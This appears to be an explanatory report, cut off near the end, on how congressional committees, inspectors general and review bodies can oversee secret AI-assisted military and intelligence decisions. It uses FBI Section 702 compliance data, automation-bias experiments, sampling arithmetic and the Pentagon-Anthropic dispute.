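# How legislatures and inspectors general can oversee AI-assisted national security decisions

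## Who reviews secret government decisions, and what AI adds to them

National security oversight means checking what armed forces and intelligence agencies do in secret. In most democracies, legislative committees, the legislature's audit office, inspectors general and independent review boards do this from outside the chain of command. They ask whether an activity was lawful, whether it worked, and whether the agency spent public money as the legislature intended.

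Governments now use artificial intelligence (AI) in many of the decisions that these bodies review. An "AI-assisted decision" is any government decision in which an AI system selected, ranked, summarised, recommended or carried out something, regardless of who signed it. A commander makes one by approving a strike from a list that software produced, and an analyst makes one by signing an assessment that a language model drafted.

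### Institutions and their powers

An inspector general is an official inside a US department or agency who audits and investigates it and reports to its head and to Congress. The Inspector General Act of 1978 and its 1988 amendments established permanent, nonpartisan inspector general offices in more than 70 federal agencies (Congressional Research Service, 2014). Inspectors general hire their own staff, see relevant agency records and publish findings and recommendations (Congressional Research Service, 2019), but they cannot order an agency to change anything.

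One inspector general covers the intelligence agencies as a group, and particular agencies such as the CIA also have their own. The group-wide inspector general has broad powers on paper. The governing statute, the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2021), grants direct access to any employee or contractor and to all records on the programmes within the office's remit. A high classification alone does not justify refusing access. But the inspector general cannot subpoena a government agency and so depends on officials' cooperation. The Director of National Intelligence, who heads the intelligence community, must discipline those who refuse to cooperate. The Director can also halt a review to protect vital national security interests, but must then explain the decision to the intelligence committees of Congress. The inspector general reports on the office's work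 twice a year and certifies whether it had full access. The *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* page of the Director's office (ODNI) lists these reports for the public, including one for April to September 2025.

The House and Senate intelligence committees authorise the agencies' budgets and oversee their activities. The Senate set up its committee in 1976 and the House in 1977, according to *Brief overview of intelligence and security oversight bodies in certain countries*, a survey by Norway's oversight body, the EOS Committee. The members are serving politicians who see classified material that most of Congress does not, question officials in closed hearings and can subpoena documents. They publish comparatively little, because most of what they learn stays classified.

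The armed services committees, one in each chamber, oversee the Defense Department. They write the annual defence authorisation act, which sets military policy and approves programmes, and they can demand testimony and documents about weapons, targeting systems and military operations. More of their work happens in public than that of the intelligence committees. A single strike can concern both sets of committees, because the targeting system is a military programme and the intelligence it uses may come from an agency that the intelligence committees oversee.

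The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, examines federal programmes, usually at a committee's request, and publishes most of its reports. Its reach is much more limited in the intelligence agencies, after a long dispute over access. In testimony to Congress, McClanahan (2023) quoted GAO's complaint that the agencies' resistance "has greatly impeded GAO's work for the intelligence committees" and endangered some of its work for other committees, including Armed Services. Congress responded by requiring a written policy on GAO's access, but the U.S. Code's *Information access by the Comptroller General of the United States* (2021) left the Director of National Intelligence to write it, in consultation with the head of GAO. The Federation of American Scientists (2011) reported that a congressional official called the draft "shockingly bad".

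The final version, ODNI's *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011), generally required agencies to cooperate with GAO and barred blanket refusals. GAO staff with the right clearances would generally get finished intelligence reports relevant to a review. For audits of core intelligence work, though, agencies would generally withhold information on collection operations, analysis and analytical techniques, counterintelligence and funding. They would never hand over intelligence sources and methods, or anything on covert action. A model that ranks intercepts or drafts assessments would probably count as an analytical technique, so GAO is least likely to see the uses of AI closest to intelligence judgements.

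Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee draws its members from both Houses of Parliament and examines the intelligence services' policies, spending and operations. Members of the Dutch review committee, the CTIVD, are not politicians. They work nearly full time and have direct access to the services' computer systems. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) in principle decides for itself what to publish, unless the government persuades a court otherwise.

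### When review happens

Reviewers can examine a decision at three points. Under prior approval, an agency may not act until a reviewer has agreed. Britain's "double lock", for example, requires both a minister and an independent judicial commissioner to approve an operation before an intelligence service may hack into a device.

Notification is a weaker check, because the agency must tell an oversight body about an activity by a deadline but doesn't need anyone's consent. For example, the War Powers Resolution requires a US president who sends forces into hostilities without a declaration of war to report to Congress within 48 hours. The operation may be well under way by the time anyone in Congress reads about it.

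In after-the-fact review, overseers inspect, audit or investigate decisions that officials have already made. The CTIVD does this by choosing a subject, searching the services' records and releasing a public version of its report. It cannot issue binding decisions in investigations that it starts itself.

The timing of a review determines what the reviewer can examine. A judge who approves an operation in advance can stop it, but sees only a plan. An inspector who arrives a year later can see what happened if someone kept the evidence, though it is too late to prevent it. AI widens this difference between what reviewers can know before and after an operation. A reviewer can approve a targeting tool before its first use, based on test results and promised safeguards, without knowing which people or buildings it will suggest as targets over the following year.

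### What AI does and what people still do

*ai and expertise*, Martin's article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes intelligence as delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on a foreign government's deliberations or listen to people planning an attack, so they rely on an intelligence service to collect and interpret that information. AI adds a further delegation inside the service, from the analyst to the software, and how much the analyst delegates varies with the task.

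Sorting and translating intercepts is the most modest case. An agency may collect far more calls and messages than its linguists can hear or read, so software transcribes, translates and ranks them by likely relevance. The analyst still decides what to search for, checks important passages against the original and chooses whether to report them. But the analyst does not read the items at the bottom of the ranking, so if the software scores a relevant message too low, no one may ever know it existed.

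Software can also flag people or objects. The Defense Department uses computer vision, software that recognises things in images, to search thousands of hours of drone footage for threatening activity and ultimately potential targets, according to *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security essay by University of Virginia law professor Ashley Deeks. A person looks at the flagged image and judges whether the object is, for example, a missile launcher. A flag on a person is harder to check by eye, because it may be based on a pattern of calls or journeys rather than anything visible.

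A system that nominates targets goes further, combining flags with other intelligence to propose particular places or people for attack. Staff officers verify the proposal, lawyers consider whether the strike would be lawful, and a commander approves or rejects it. Legally, these human steps matter most, but their value depends on how much time and independent information the people have. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A related problem is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

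An analyst can have a language model summarise source reports and write a first draft, then correct it, check the sources and sign it. The analyst remains responsible for the judgement, but the model has already selected and ordered the facts. Pressure to work this way is growing. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, former CIA senior analyst Schlickenmaier warns that US intelligence agencies risk becoming obsolete unless they change how they produce intelligence. AI drafting directly concerns overseers because some of the drafts are addressed to them. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials speaking with pride of using AI this way.

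An AI agent is a system that takes its own steps towards a goal. It may search databases, run code, send messages and choose its next action from the results. People are involved only beforehand, when they set the goal and permissions, and afterwards, when they may read the log. One reason a military would accept this limited human role is speed. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) summarises a lecture in which Deeks said that the United States and its allies will need to respond to cyber attacks faster than people can. Deeks added that the same speed could let a clash between two countries' tools grow into open conflict almost by accident.

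### How widely the US military uses these tools

The best public figures come from the Pentagon. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. A senior official said at a conference that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said there that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. That is an average of about 340 a day. An overseer would also need to know how many of those targets the software found, how many planners already had on file, and how long anyone spent on each, none of which can be learned from the total. The system's uses are still spreading. In June 2026 the Marine Corps added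 an AI tool for operational reporting (Terrill 2026, *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*).

GenAI.mil is a much more ordinary product, a portal through which Defense Department staff use commercial models such as Gemini and ChatGPT. The department opened it in December 2025. By September 2026, 1.7 million of its roughly 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day, according to officials quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher figure in its headline. The two counts are hard to reconcile, but either one means that more than half the department has tried the tool.

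Many of these people are doing office work on an unclassified network, so not every prompt is a national security decision. Two details matter more for oversight than the number of users. Harper notes that staff had used the portal to build 100,000 agents by April, so automated steps no longer come only from a few programme offices whose contracts a committee can demand to see. Officials also plan to put frontier models, the most capable ones available, on the secret and top-secret networks and into special access programmes, which further restrict who may know about them.

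### The double black box

Deeks calls the use of AI in secret national security decisions a "double black box". The outer box is classification, which hides these decisions from the public and from much of the government. The inner box is the AI system, because its users, and often its programmers, cannot see why it reached a given recommendation. Deeks argues in Just Security that the combination makes it harder for outsiders to check the executive and leaves officials without a full understanding of the decisions they make. The argument applies even when officials act in good faith, because secrecy also encourages sloppiness and groupthink among people who mean well.

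Government secrecy and AI opacity cause separate problems. A simple, fully explainable scoring rule would still escape outside scrutiny if nobody outside the agency knew about it. An opaque model in public use attracts scrutiny even from people who never see how it works. If a welfare agency's software wrongly stops payments, the people who lose money notice. They complain, and some of them sue. A judge can order the agency to produce documents, and reporters compare cases until they find a pattern.

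Secrecy breaks that sequence at the start. People flagged by an intelligence agency's software usually never learn of it, and survivors of a strike are unlikely to know whether an algorithm helped choose the target. Courts cannot act until someone sues, and people rarely sue over harm they do not know about. Even when a case is brought, Deeks points out, judges defer heavily to the executive on national security. Reporters can publish what sources tell them, but they seldom see enough records to distinguish a single mistake from a fault that affects thousands of decisions. Finding errors therefore falls mostly to the few institutions with clearances, but one of them, Congress, relies on the executive for much of its information. Deeks would supplement these institutions with less obvious watchers, such as foreign allies and technology companies.

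### The question and five answers to it

There are five competing views on how committees, audit offices, inspectors general and review boards can check secret, AI-assisted decisions that come faster than any outsider can read the files. Many people hold more than one of these views.

- Overseers mainly need technical staff, because they already have wide legal powers and too few people who can question an AI system's builders on equal terms.
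- Overseers must hear about important uses of AI sooner, while there is still time to object.
- Agencies must keep decision records, meaning stored material from which a reviewer can reconstruct what the system received, what it produced and what people did with it.
- Overseers need direct access to agencies' systems, together with their own software for searching and testing what they find there, because an agency that selects the documents also shapes the findings.
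- Agencies' own controls, such as testing, legal review and automatic monitoring, should carry most of the load, because only people inside can act at the speed of the systems, and outside bodies should check that those controls work.

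## Why reviewing files one at a time falls behind

Outside reviewers have traditionally checked secret decisions by reading files. An inspector pulls a case, works out what the officers knew and did, interviews someone if the papers leave gaps, and moves on to the next. This method can be very thorough. Senate staff, for example, spent several years working through the CIA's records on its detention programme. But nobody can read every file at an agency that makes a million AI-assisted decisions a year, so reviewers have to sample.

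### What a random sample can find

Suppose that a share p of an agency's decisions are faulty and a reviewer picks n of them at random. Each file has a chance of 1 − p of being sound, so the chance that all n are sound is (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one fault is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose an agency makes 1,000,000 AI-assisted decisions a year, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are faulty. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault, reviewers must read 2,995 files. If each file takes three hours and a full-time reviewer works 1,500 hours a year, that is a year's work for six people. They will have read 0.3% of the decisions and can expect to find about three faults, leaving about 997 undetected.

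Three faults are also too few to show how big the problem is. The 95% confidence interval for the number of faulty decisions across the agency runs from about 200 to about 2,900. A committee might take no action over 200 faulty decisions but hold hearings about 2,900. A sample with no faults would also leave much uncertain, because even if the files contained a thousand faults, one sample in twenty would include none of them.

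Rare faults are a much bigger problem for file-by-file review than a large number of decisions. If the fault rate stayed at 0.1%, the same 2,995 files would be enough for ten million decisions. At one faulty decision in 10,000, reviewers would need 29,956 files, which is a year's work for 60 people. Some of the mistakes that matter most in national security, such as a strike on the wrong building, may be at least that rare.

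The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they read. If they miss half, they need to review 5,990 files, which takes twelve people. Missing half is quite possible with AI-drafted material, because a summary that leaves out the one dissenting source reads as smoothly as a good one. Reviewers will notice the omission only if they go back to the original reports.

### Errors that share a cause

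Now suppose that all 1,000 faults came from one version of one model, which the agency used for 20,000 decisions before replacing it. The fault rate among those decisions is 5%, so reviewing 59 of their files gives the same 95% chance of finding at least one fault. That takes 177 hours, or about six weeks of one person's working year.

AI errors are likely to cluster because a model handles similar cases in much the same way, whereas two tired analysts will usually make different mistakes. If an update causes a model to misread a dialect or confuse two kinds of vehicle, it will keep making that mistake until someone notices.

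The saving depends on knowing which version to check, though. The 20,000 decisions are a fiftieth of the agency's yearly total. If there were 50 versions of equal size and the reviewer had no reason to suspect any of them, the reviewer would have to read 59 files from each, or 2,950 in all, which is about the original workload. To read fewer, the reviewer needs a lead, such as a recent update, a poor test result or a complaint from an analyst.

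A broad sample can supply the lead if each file records which version produced it. For faults concentrated in one version, adding that field to the log can help more than adding several staff. Suppose the six reviewers' three faults all come from the same version. If faults were spread evenly over 50 versions, that would happen by chance about once in 2,500 times, so the reviewers would have good reason to check that version's other decisions next. If nobody had recorded the version, they would have three apparently unrelated mistakes and nothing to lead them to the other 997.

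It is worth nothing when the faults really are scattered. If every version gets one decision in a thousand wrong, sorting by version leaves the reviewers with 2,995 files to read. Faults may also cluster in some way that the agency never recorded, such as by language, by sensor or by the unit using the tool. And an agency that rents a model from a supplier may not know exactly when the supplier changed it. (What else a decision record should hold is a question for later.)

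In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight from systemic oversight, two jobs that file review tends to mix. In real-time oversight, someone corrects or stops a single output before it does harm. In systemic oversight, someone studies results in bulk, over days or weeks, and has the system recalibrated, retrained or redesigned. An outside inspector who reads old files one by one sees single outputs too late to correct them, so the review is useful mainly when it reveals something about the system.

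### Millions of searches at the FBI

The fullest public record of mass review in a secret programme concerns the FBI. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the US government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. The collection also includes Americans' communications with those foreigners. The FBI holds part of it, and its staff search it using terms such as names, phone numbers and email addresses. People type these searches, so they are not themselves AI-assisted decisions, but they pose the same problem for a reviewer because they are small, secret, legally restricted and very numerous.

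A search must aim to find foreign intelligence, be based on specific facts suggesting that it will, and be narrow enough not to return much else. Extra rules apply to searches for "US persons", meaning mainly citizens and permanent residents. The yearly counts below come from the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), except the last row, which comes from ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

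| Twelve months to the end of November | FBI searches for US persons |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

These figures count distinct search terms, so a name that ten agents looked up counts once. They can overstate the number of Americans involved. The FBI can run many searches together as a "batch job", and ODNI explains that if one term in a batch of 50 relates to a US person, the FBI counts all 50. Most of the jump in 2021 came from batch jobs in a single investigation into foreign hackers' attempts to compromise US infrastructure.

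The Justice Department's National Security Division reviews the FBI's searches. Until 2024 it checked only a sample, and in 2023 the court that supervises the programme pointed out that serious violations could have gone undetected as a result. An April 2024 law, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, then required the department to check every search that the FBI labels as a US person search within 180 days. The division cannot access the FBI's search systems itself. The FBI sends it logs each week, and the division emails the person who ran a search if something is unclear.

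Checking every search became practical only because the number of searches fell so sharply. Assuming each check takes ten minutes, the 2021 total would have kept about 330 reviewers busy for a year. The 9,089 searches in the first year under the new law, a count that includes repeats, would have needed one reviewer. An agency that is bringing in AI should expect the amount it has to check to rise.

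The fall in searches may also have had a downside. Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses feared that staff were no longer running searches they ought to run, and some said colleagues worried about "FISA jail", meaning the consequences of a faulty search. But nobody has properly analysed why the numbers fell, and none of the interviewees who ran searches said they were personally reluctant.

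The share of reviewed searches that failed the legal test also fell, from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022 and 0.7% (68 of 9,089 labelled searches) in the year from April 2024. The comparison is rough because the division moved from checking samples to checking all US person searches during that period. Including procedural lapses such as a missing approval, the division found fault with 127 of the labelled searches in the last year, or 1.4%.

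The division still sampled searches that the FBI had not labelled as concerning US persons. A random sample of 498 from across the FBI contained four faulty searches. Reviews of 18 field offices and one headquarters division covered another 10,667 and found 149 faulty ones. When about 1% of searches are faulty, samples of this size will usually show that faults exist. If the true rate had been 0.1%, as at the imaginary agency, a sample of 498 would have had only a 39% chance of containing at least one faulty search.

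The faults were also clustered. One user, who was searching for spam to mark it as unimportant, accounted for 43 of the 149 faults. Another, relying on outdated guidance, ran 37 of the 66 US person searches that reviewers found wrongly labelled as foreign. The clusters were far larger in earlier years. A single batch job covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and batch jobs produced tens of thousands of improper searches between 2019 and 2021.

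Some of the most effective remedies addressed the source of a cluster of violations rather than individual searches. Until 2021, the FBI's software included Section 702 data in a search unless the user opted out, so people searched intercepted messages without meaning to. Reversing that default removed most of these accidental violations. The FBI also began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batch jobs in 2021, and for all batch jobs in September 2023. No quarter since March 2022 has had more than 53 approved batch jobs, so the division can review every one. Since the rule was extended to all batch jobs, the division has found only two searches in them that failed the legal test.

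For all these rates, the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General relied on the division's legal judgements, and the division relied on the FBI's logs. The Office did not examine individual searches itself, which is an important limitation.

### The filter that kept no log

The logs turned out to be incomplete. The FBI's main search system had a filter that let a user pick a phone number or email address under surveillance, list everyone who had been in contact with it, and read the messages of anyone on the list. The FBI had treated this as a way of sorting results the user already had, and had not set up the system to record each use.

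During office visits, Justice Department lawyers have sometimes spotted troublesome features of the system while watching FBI staff use it. Around August 2024, they learned of the filter and told the court. They concluded that picking a person from the list was a new search, and that some of the people picked were probably Americans. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025, rebuilt it so that each use counted as a search and triggered the usual prompts, and later switched it back on with the department's agreement.

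No one can now say how many of the earlier searches broke the rules. The lawyers thought most would have met the legal test if the original search did, because the filter only narrowed its results. That argument is reasonable, but it does not cover the approvals and written reasons that the law also requires for US person searches. Nothing prompted users to supply either, so searches for Americans through the filter probably lacked both.

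People who follow the programme disagree about how much this matters. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, a civil liberties group, called it an "enormous caveat" to the reported improvement in congressional testimony. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, was less concerned, noting that the FBI now records and restricts use of the tool as if each use were a separate search. Both points are sound, but the recent fix does not correct the older figures. The government's fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* gives a compliance rate of 98.9%. That rate covers US person searches that the FBI had identified and the Justice Department had reviewed, so it could not have included any search that the FBI never logged.

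There may be more such tools. The court issued another opinion on 17 March 2026. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee confirmed in a letter, reproduced in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (Senator Ron Wyden's office, 2026), that Congress had received it in classified form. The public knows its contents only through the press. The American Prospect (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the judge objected to tools agencies had built to help analysts process messages. According to the Brennan Center's summary of the press coverage, the FBI has been using a similar filter without following the 2024 law, and the NSA and CIA reportedly have comparable tools. The opinion was still secret at the end of October, and Laperruque (2026) argues in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that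 this secrecy is unlawful. The reports of continuing violations are credible but hard to weigh until the government releases the opinion.

By August 2024 the division was already checking every labelled US person search in the logs, so more reviewers would not have found the missing searches. The sampling formula is valid only if every decision is on the list the reviewer draws from, and the missing searches were never on it. The same thing could easily happen with AI, because an agency may think of software that ranks messages as a display feature and log only what the analyst does next.

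### Why a signature does not solve the problem

One answer is that outsiders need not check every decision, because a responsible official has already checked and signed for each one. The FBI's experience offers some support. Since April 2024 the FBI has required a lawyer's approval for US person searches, except in emergencies, and users must write down the facts that justify each search. The inspector general thought the written reasons had probably reduced the number of faulty searches, and Justice Department officials also partly credited the lawyers' approvals.

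The same record shows that a lawyer's approval of a search does not ensure that the user runs the search as approved. Of the 68 US person searches that failed the legal test, 37 failed because the user mistyped the search term. In another 13, the user ran a broader search than the lawyer had approved. An official who approves an AI agent's task in advance faces a similar problem, with many more steps between the approval and the result.

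Approval can also become a routine click. At first the FBI let users choose their justification from a menu of common reasons, but in 2021 the court doubted that this amounted to a statement of facts. The FBI switched to free text. Reviewers then found people using workarounds to read results without entering a reason, so the FBI changed the system again to require one before the search ran.

Time is also a constraint. US forces struck roughly 340 targets a day in Iran. Ten minutes' thought about each would have taken 57 hours a day, a full day's work for about seven people.

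Even people with time to think may defer to an AI system. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested automation bias in a national security setting. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and varied how competent they said the adviser was. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to over-reliance, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the adviser's supposed competence also affected the results.

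If the pattern holds inside government, a short introductory course could do harm by moving staff from mild suspicion to misplaced confidence. Whether it holds is quite uncertain, because the participants were members of the public doing a brief online task, with no commander waiting and no one's life at stake. A trained imagery analyst also knows about aircraft, and the experiment provides little evidence about how that knowledge combines with knowledge of AI.

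In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024), participants saw a quick series of images, each marked as hostile or not, and then had to recall how one of them had been marked and decide whether to attack it. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion, and participants could change their minds. When the robot disagreed, they reversed themselves in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

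The drop is striking, but the task was designed to leave people unsure. They had only a glimpse to go on and nothing to look up, and taking advice is sensible when your own memory is weak and you have no reason to think the adviser is useless. Real targeting staff can consult other intelligence and have some experience of how often a tool is right. The result is most relevant when they lose those advantages, either because the system uses data they cannot inspect or because the next recommendation is already waiting.

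Neither experiment gives a rate that an overseer could apply to a real agency. That would require a similar test on serving officers, using their own tools and working at their normal pace. The studies do show that a person in the loop can produce a worse outcome than their unaided judgement would have. Gaube and colleagues warn of a related failure, in which an organisation creates an illusion of human control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

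A careful approval and a careless one look the same to someone reading the files afterwards. Counting how often officers rejected the system's advice helps only a little. If they accepted 98% of its recommendations, the system may have been very good or the officers may have stopped checking. The reviewer cannot tell which without independently finding out how many of the recommendations were wrong.

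## The view that overseers mainly need technical staff

Finding out how often an AI system is wrong takes someone who knows how to test it, and oversight bodies have few such people. Some see this shortage as the main problem. Overseers can already demand records, but that power is of little use if nobody on the staff knows which records to ask for or what they mean. A committee can also hire an engineer faster than it can obtain new powers, because new powers require Congress to pass a law, and agency lawyers then argue over what the law means.

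Committees already receive a lot of information. A Just Security article on congressional oversight, the last in a series on obstacles to AI in the intelligence agencies, describes hundreds of reports, briefings, calls and hearings a year. Committee staff who feel uninformed ask for more detail but still feel uninformed after they receive it.

Adam Smith, the top Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said in 2026 that Congress could not see enough of how the military was using AI in its strikes on Iran. He concluded, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, that members should pay more attention and learn more. The problem he described seems to be a lack of knowledge rather than of legal authority, although Smith, as a member of the minority party, could not have issued a subpoena alone.

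### A warning in 2019 and what came of it

Michael Atkinson, then the inspector general for the intelligence community, warned of the shortage in a report to Congress released in May 2019. He noted plans to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on AI for national security, but little sign that anyone was giving priority to paying for its oversight. This mismatch could lead to an "accountability deficit", Strout reported for the defence news site C4ISRNET. According to MeriTalk, Atkinson also wrote that "reassuring statements" about lawful use would not be enough, and that the agencies would have to show the public that those statements were true.

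Atkinson's office took modest first steps, inviting AI experts to speak to other inspectors general and briefing the congressional committees. Federal Times reported that by November 2019 the office was compiling lists of the agencies' AI projects and of training courses, and was exploring the idea of a group in which inspectors general could work together.

Congress later ordered audits in the intelligence authorisation act for fiscal 2023, but their terms favoured fast adoption. According to the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for April to September 2024, the office had to examine how ODNI was developing and acquiring AI, whether it was carrying out the act, how it coordinated with the agencies, and what the barriers to "accelerated adoption" were. None of these four items directly covered whether the tools gave correct answers or whether analysts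 checked them. The office also had to compare ODNI's efforts with principles in the act. Twelve inspector general offices met monthly to discuss their audits and planned to stop once the audits were finished.

The Intelligence Community Inspector General finished its review in December 2024. Its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) says briefly that ODNI was adopting AI, that some barriers were slowing adoption, and that the office made no recommendations. The Defense Intelligence Agency Office of the Inspector General's *Artificial Intelligence Capabilities for Intelligence Collection and Analysis* (2025) summarises an audit that produced ten recommendations and also looked for barriers to faster adoption. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024) covers the two of the act's 13 requirements for which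 that department was mainly responsible. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI was still in the early stages of using AI, though it had written a policy, set up an ethics council and listed its uses.

The work gave auditors some practice. At a meeting in September 2024, for example, they discussed how to test machine learning tools. But the community-wide office then had little time to use what it had learned, because between October 2024 and March 2025 it delayed or deferred all of its discretionary work while it cleared a backlog of tasks from Congress. The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) credits the office's earlier discussions with Congress for new AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 intelligence act. The office does not list AI as the subject of any of the 12 projects it had under way in March 2026, although one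 is an inspection of a sensitive programme that it does not describe.

This history only partly supports the case for technical staff. Six years after Atkinson's warning, the office still complained of an "enduring gap" between its resources and its workload. But engineers given the same assignment would also have spent 2024 looking for obstacles to adoption, because Congress chose that question.

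The office's 2026 requests also suggest that technical staff are not its main need. It asked Congress for investigators with law enforcement powers, better tracking of whistleblower complaints, and authority to set binding procedures for work that overlaps with other inspectors general, but not for AI specialists. It also reported that, despite its legal right of direct access, it had no technical means of reaching most records outside ODNI. It often has to ask the agencies for information, and the people who answer may be close to the activity under review. A data scientist hired by the office would still be unable to reach most of those records directly.

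### What Deeks asks of each overseer

Ashley Deeks argues broadly for strengthening existing overseers in *The Double Black Box*, a 2025 book that shares its title with the essay. Deeks considers the use of AI in secret national security work inevitable and thinks no single institution can check it. Deeks starts with Congress, the courts, agency lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers because they already have legal roles and at least some access to secrets. In Just Security, Deeks blames Congress's difficulties on thin staffing, limited expertise and politics.

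Deeks nevertheless asks the most of Congress. It could pass a framework law for high-risk AI, modelled on the covert action statute, which requires a president to approve an operation in writing and inform the intelligence committees. If members cannot agree on that, they could at least require the executive to report on how it uses AI in national security. Patel (2025), reviewing the book in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, lists other proposals, including notification of certain AI-assisted decisions and a ban on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. Deeks would also create a joint committee on AI with a permanent staff to act as an in-house think tank. This proposal most directly addresses the shortage of skill, because members and their aides move on, while permanent staff could build up knowledge over many years.

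Deeks wants agency lawyers to come in earlier and help decide whether to use machine learning for a task at all, and which data and parameters the software should use or avoid. For high-risk tools, officials from several agencies would review proposals together, much as they did for targeted killings under Presidents Obama and Biden. The lawyers need technical help of their own, since Deeks expects them to struggle to trace a system's training data, especially when a contractor did the training.

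Inspectors general and whistleblowers matter more once a tool is in use. An engineer who knows that a targeting model failed a test can lawfully take the classified results to an inspector general, who can demand the rest of the file. But the inspector general may not act on the warning if nobody in the office can tell a serious failure from a routine one.

Deeks adds allies, state and local governments and technology companies because the federal government needs their cooperation. An ally that fights alongside US forces will probably see some of their AI tools and can refuse to join an operation that uses them. A company can decline to build a tool. The public also has some indirect influence, since agencies often adapt commercial products and the companies that sell them care what customers think.

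Patel, who co-directs the Brennan Center's national security programme, questions parts of this plan, including whether members of Congress and their staffs could evaluate detailed information on AI systems if they got it. That doubt is an argument for hiring people who can. But Patel and Deeks both acknowledge that Congress may have little appetite for oversight when both parties see AI as essential to competition with China. Better staff would not remove that obstacle, because a committee chair who does not want to hear about a problem can ignore technical advice as easily as legal advice.

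Patel suggests that Congress set minimum staffing levels for agencies' internal oversight offices, require some staff to evaluate AI, and perhaps tie the offices' funding to the agency's AI spending. If Congress did the same for inspectors general, it would directly address the imbalance Atkinson described, because overseers' budgets would have to grow with the agency's AI budget.

### The Anthropic dispute

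The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showed how well a company can act as a check. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. Common Cause (2026), a campaign group, cited a February Axios report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given the company until that Friday to back down. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that Senator Warren's office said the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries such as Huawei.

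Unlike most overseers, Anthropic controlled a product the military wanted and knew the product's weaknesses. An essay in Lawfare describes the company's objection as a contractor's warning that the technology was not fit for the purpose.

But the Pentagon had other suppliers. In March, Senator Warner's office (2026) wrote to AI companies that had reportedly agreed in principle to "any lawful use" of their models by the military. One company's refusal changes little if the Pentagon can switch to a more accommodating supplier. The dispute also didn't quickly change military operations. NOTUS, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that US forces paired Anthropic's software with Maven to plan strikes on Iran even after Pentagon officials had announced a ban on the company.

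On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, although a federal court in California had found in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

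The majority's reasoning is a serious problem for this part of Deeks's plan. A company can restrain the military only if it keeps some control over its product, and the court allowed the government to treat that control as a danger. The government's concern is reasonable, because a commander who relies on a model in combat needs to know that its maker will not alter or withdraw it. But while the ruling stands, other suppliers have good reason not to ask for conditions.

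There is also a democratic objection to relying on companies. Common Cause argued that if surveillance law needs to adapt to AI, Congress rather than contract negotiators should change it. The Lawfare essay similarly argues that private companies should not have to guard against the misuse of military AI.

The dispute helped overseers mainly by becoming public. Senators began asking suppliers which models the military would get and on what terms, and some members of Congress have proposed limits. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) argues that those proposals have important gaps. On this evidence, companies are more useful for alerting overseers to a problem than for stopping a government that has decided to go ahead.

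### What a technically able reviewer asks

GAO published an AI Accountability Framework in 2021 for federal agencies and the auditors who examine them. It has four parts:

- **Governance:** who is responsible for the system, what it is supposed to achieve, and whether the agency has people with the skills to run it.
- **Data:** where the data used to build and operate the system came from, and whether they are reliable and representative.
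- **Performance:** whether the results meet measures that the agency defined, and how people supervise the system.
- **Monitoring:** whether the agency keeps checking the system after launch, and whether it still suits its purpose as conditions change.

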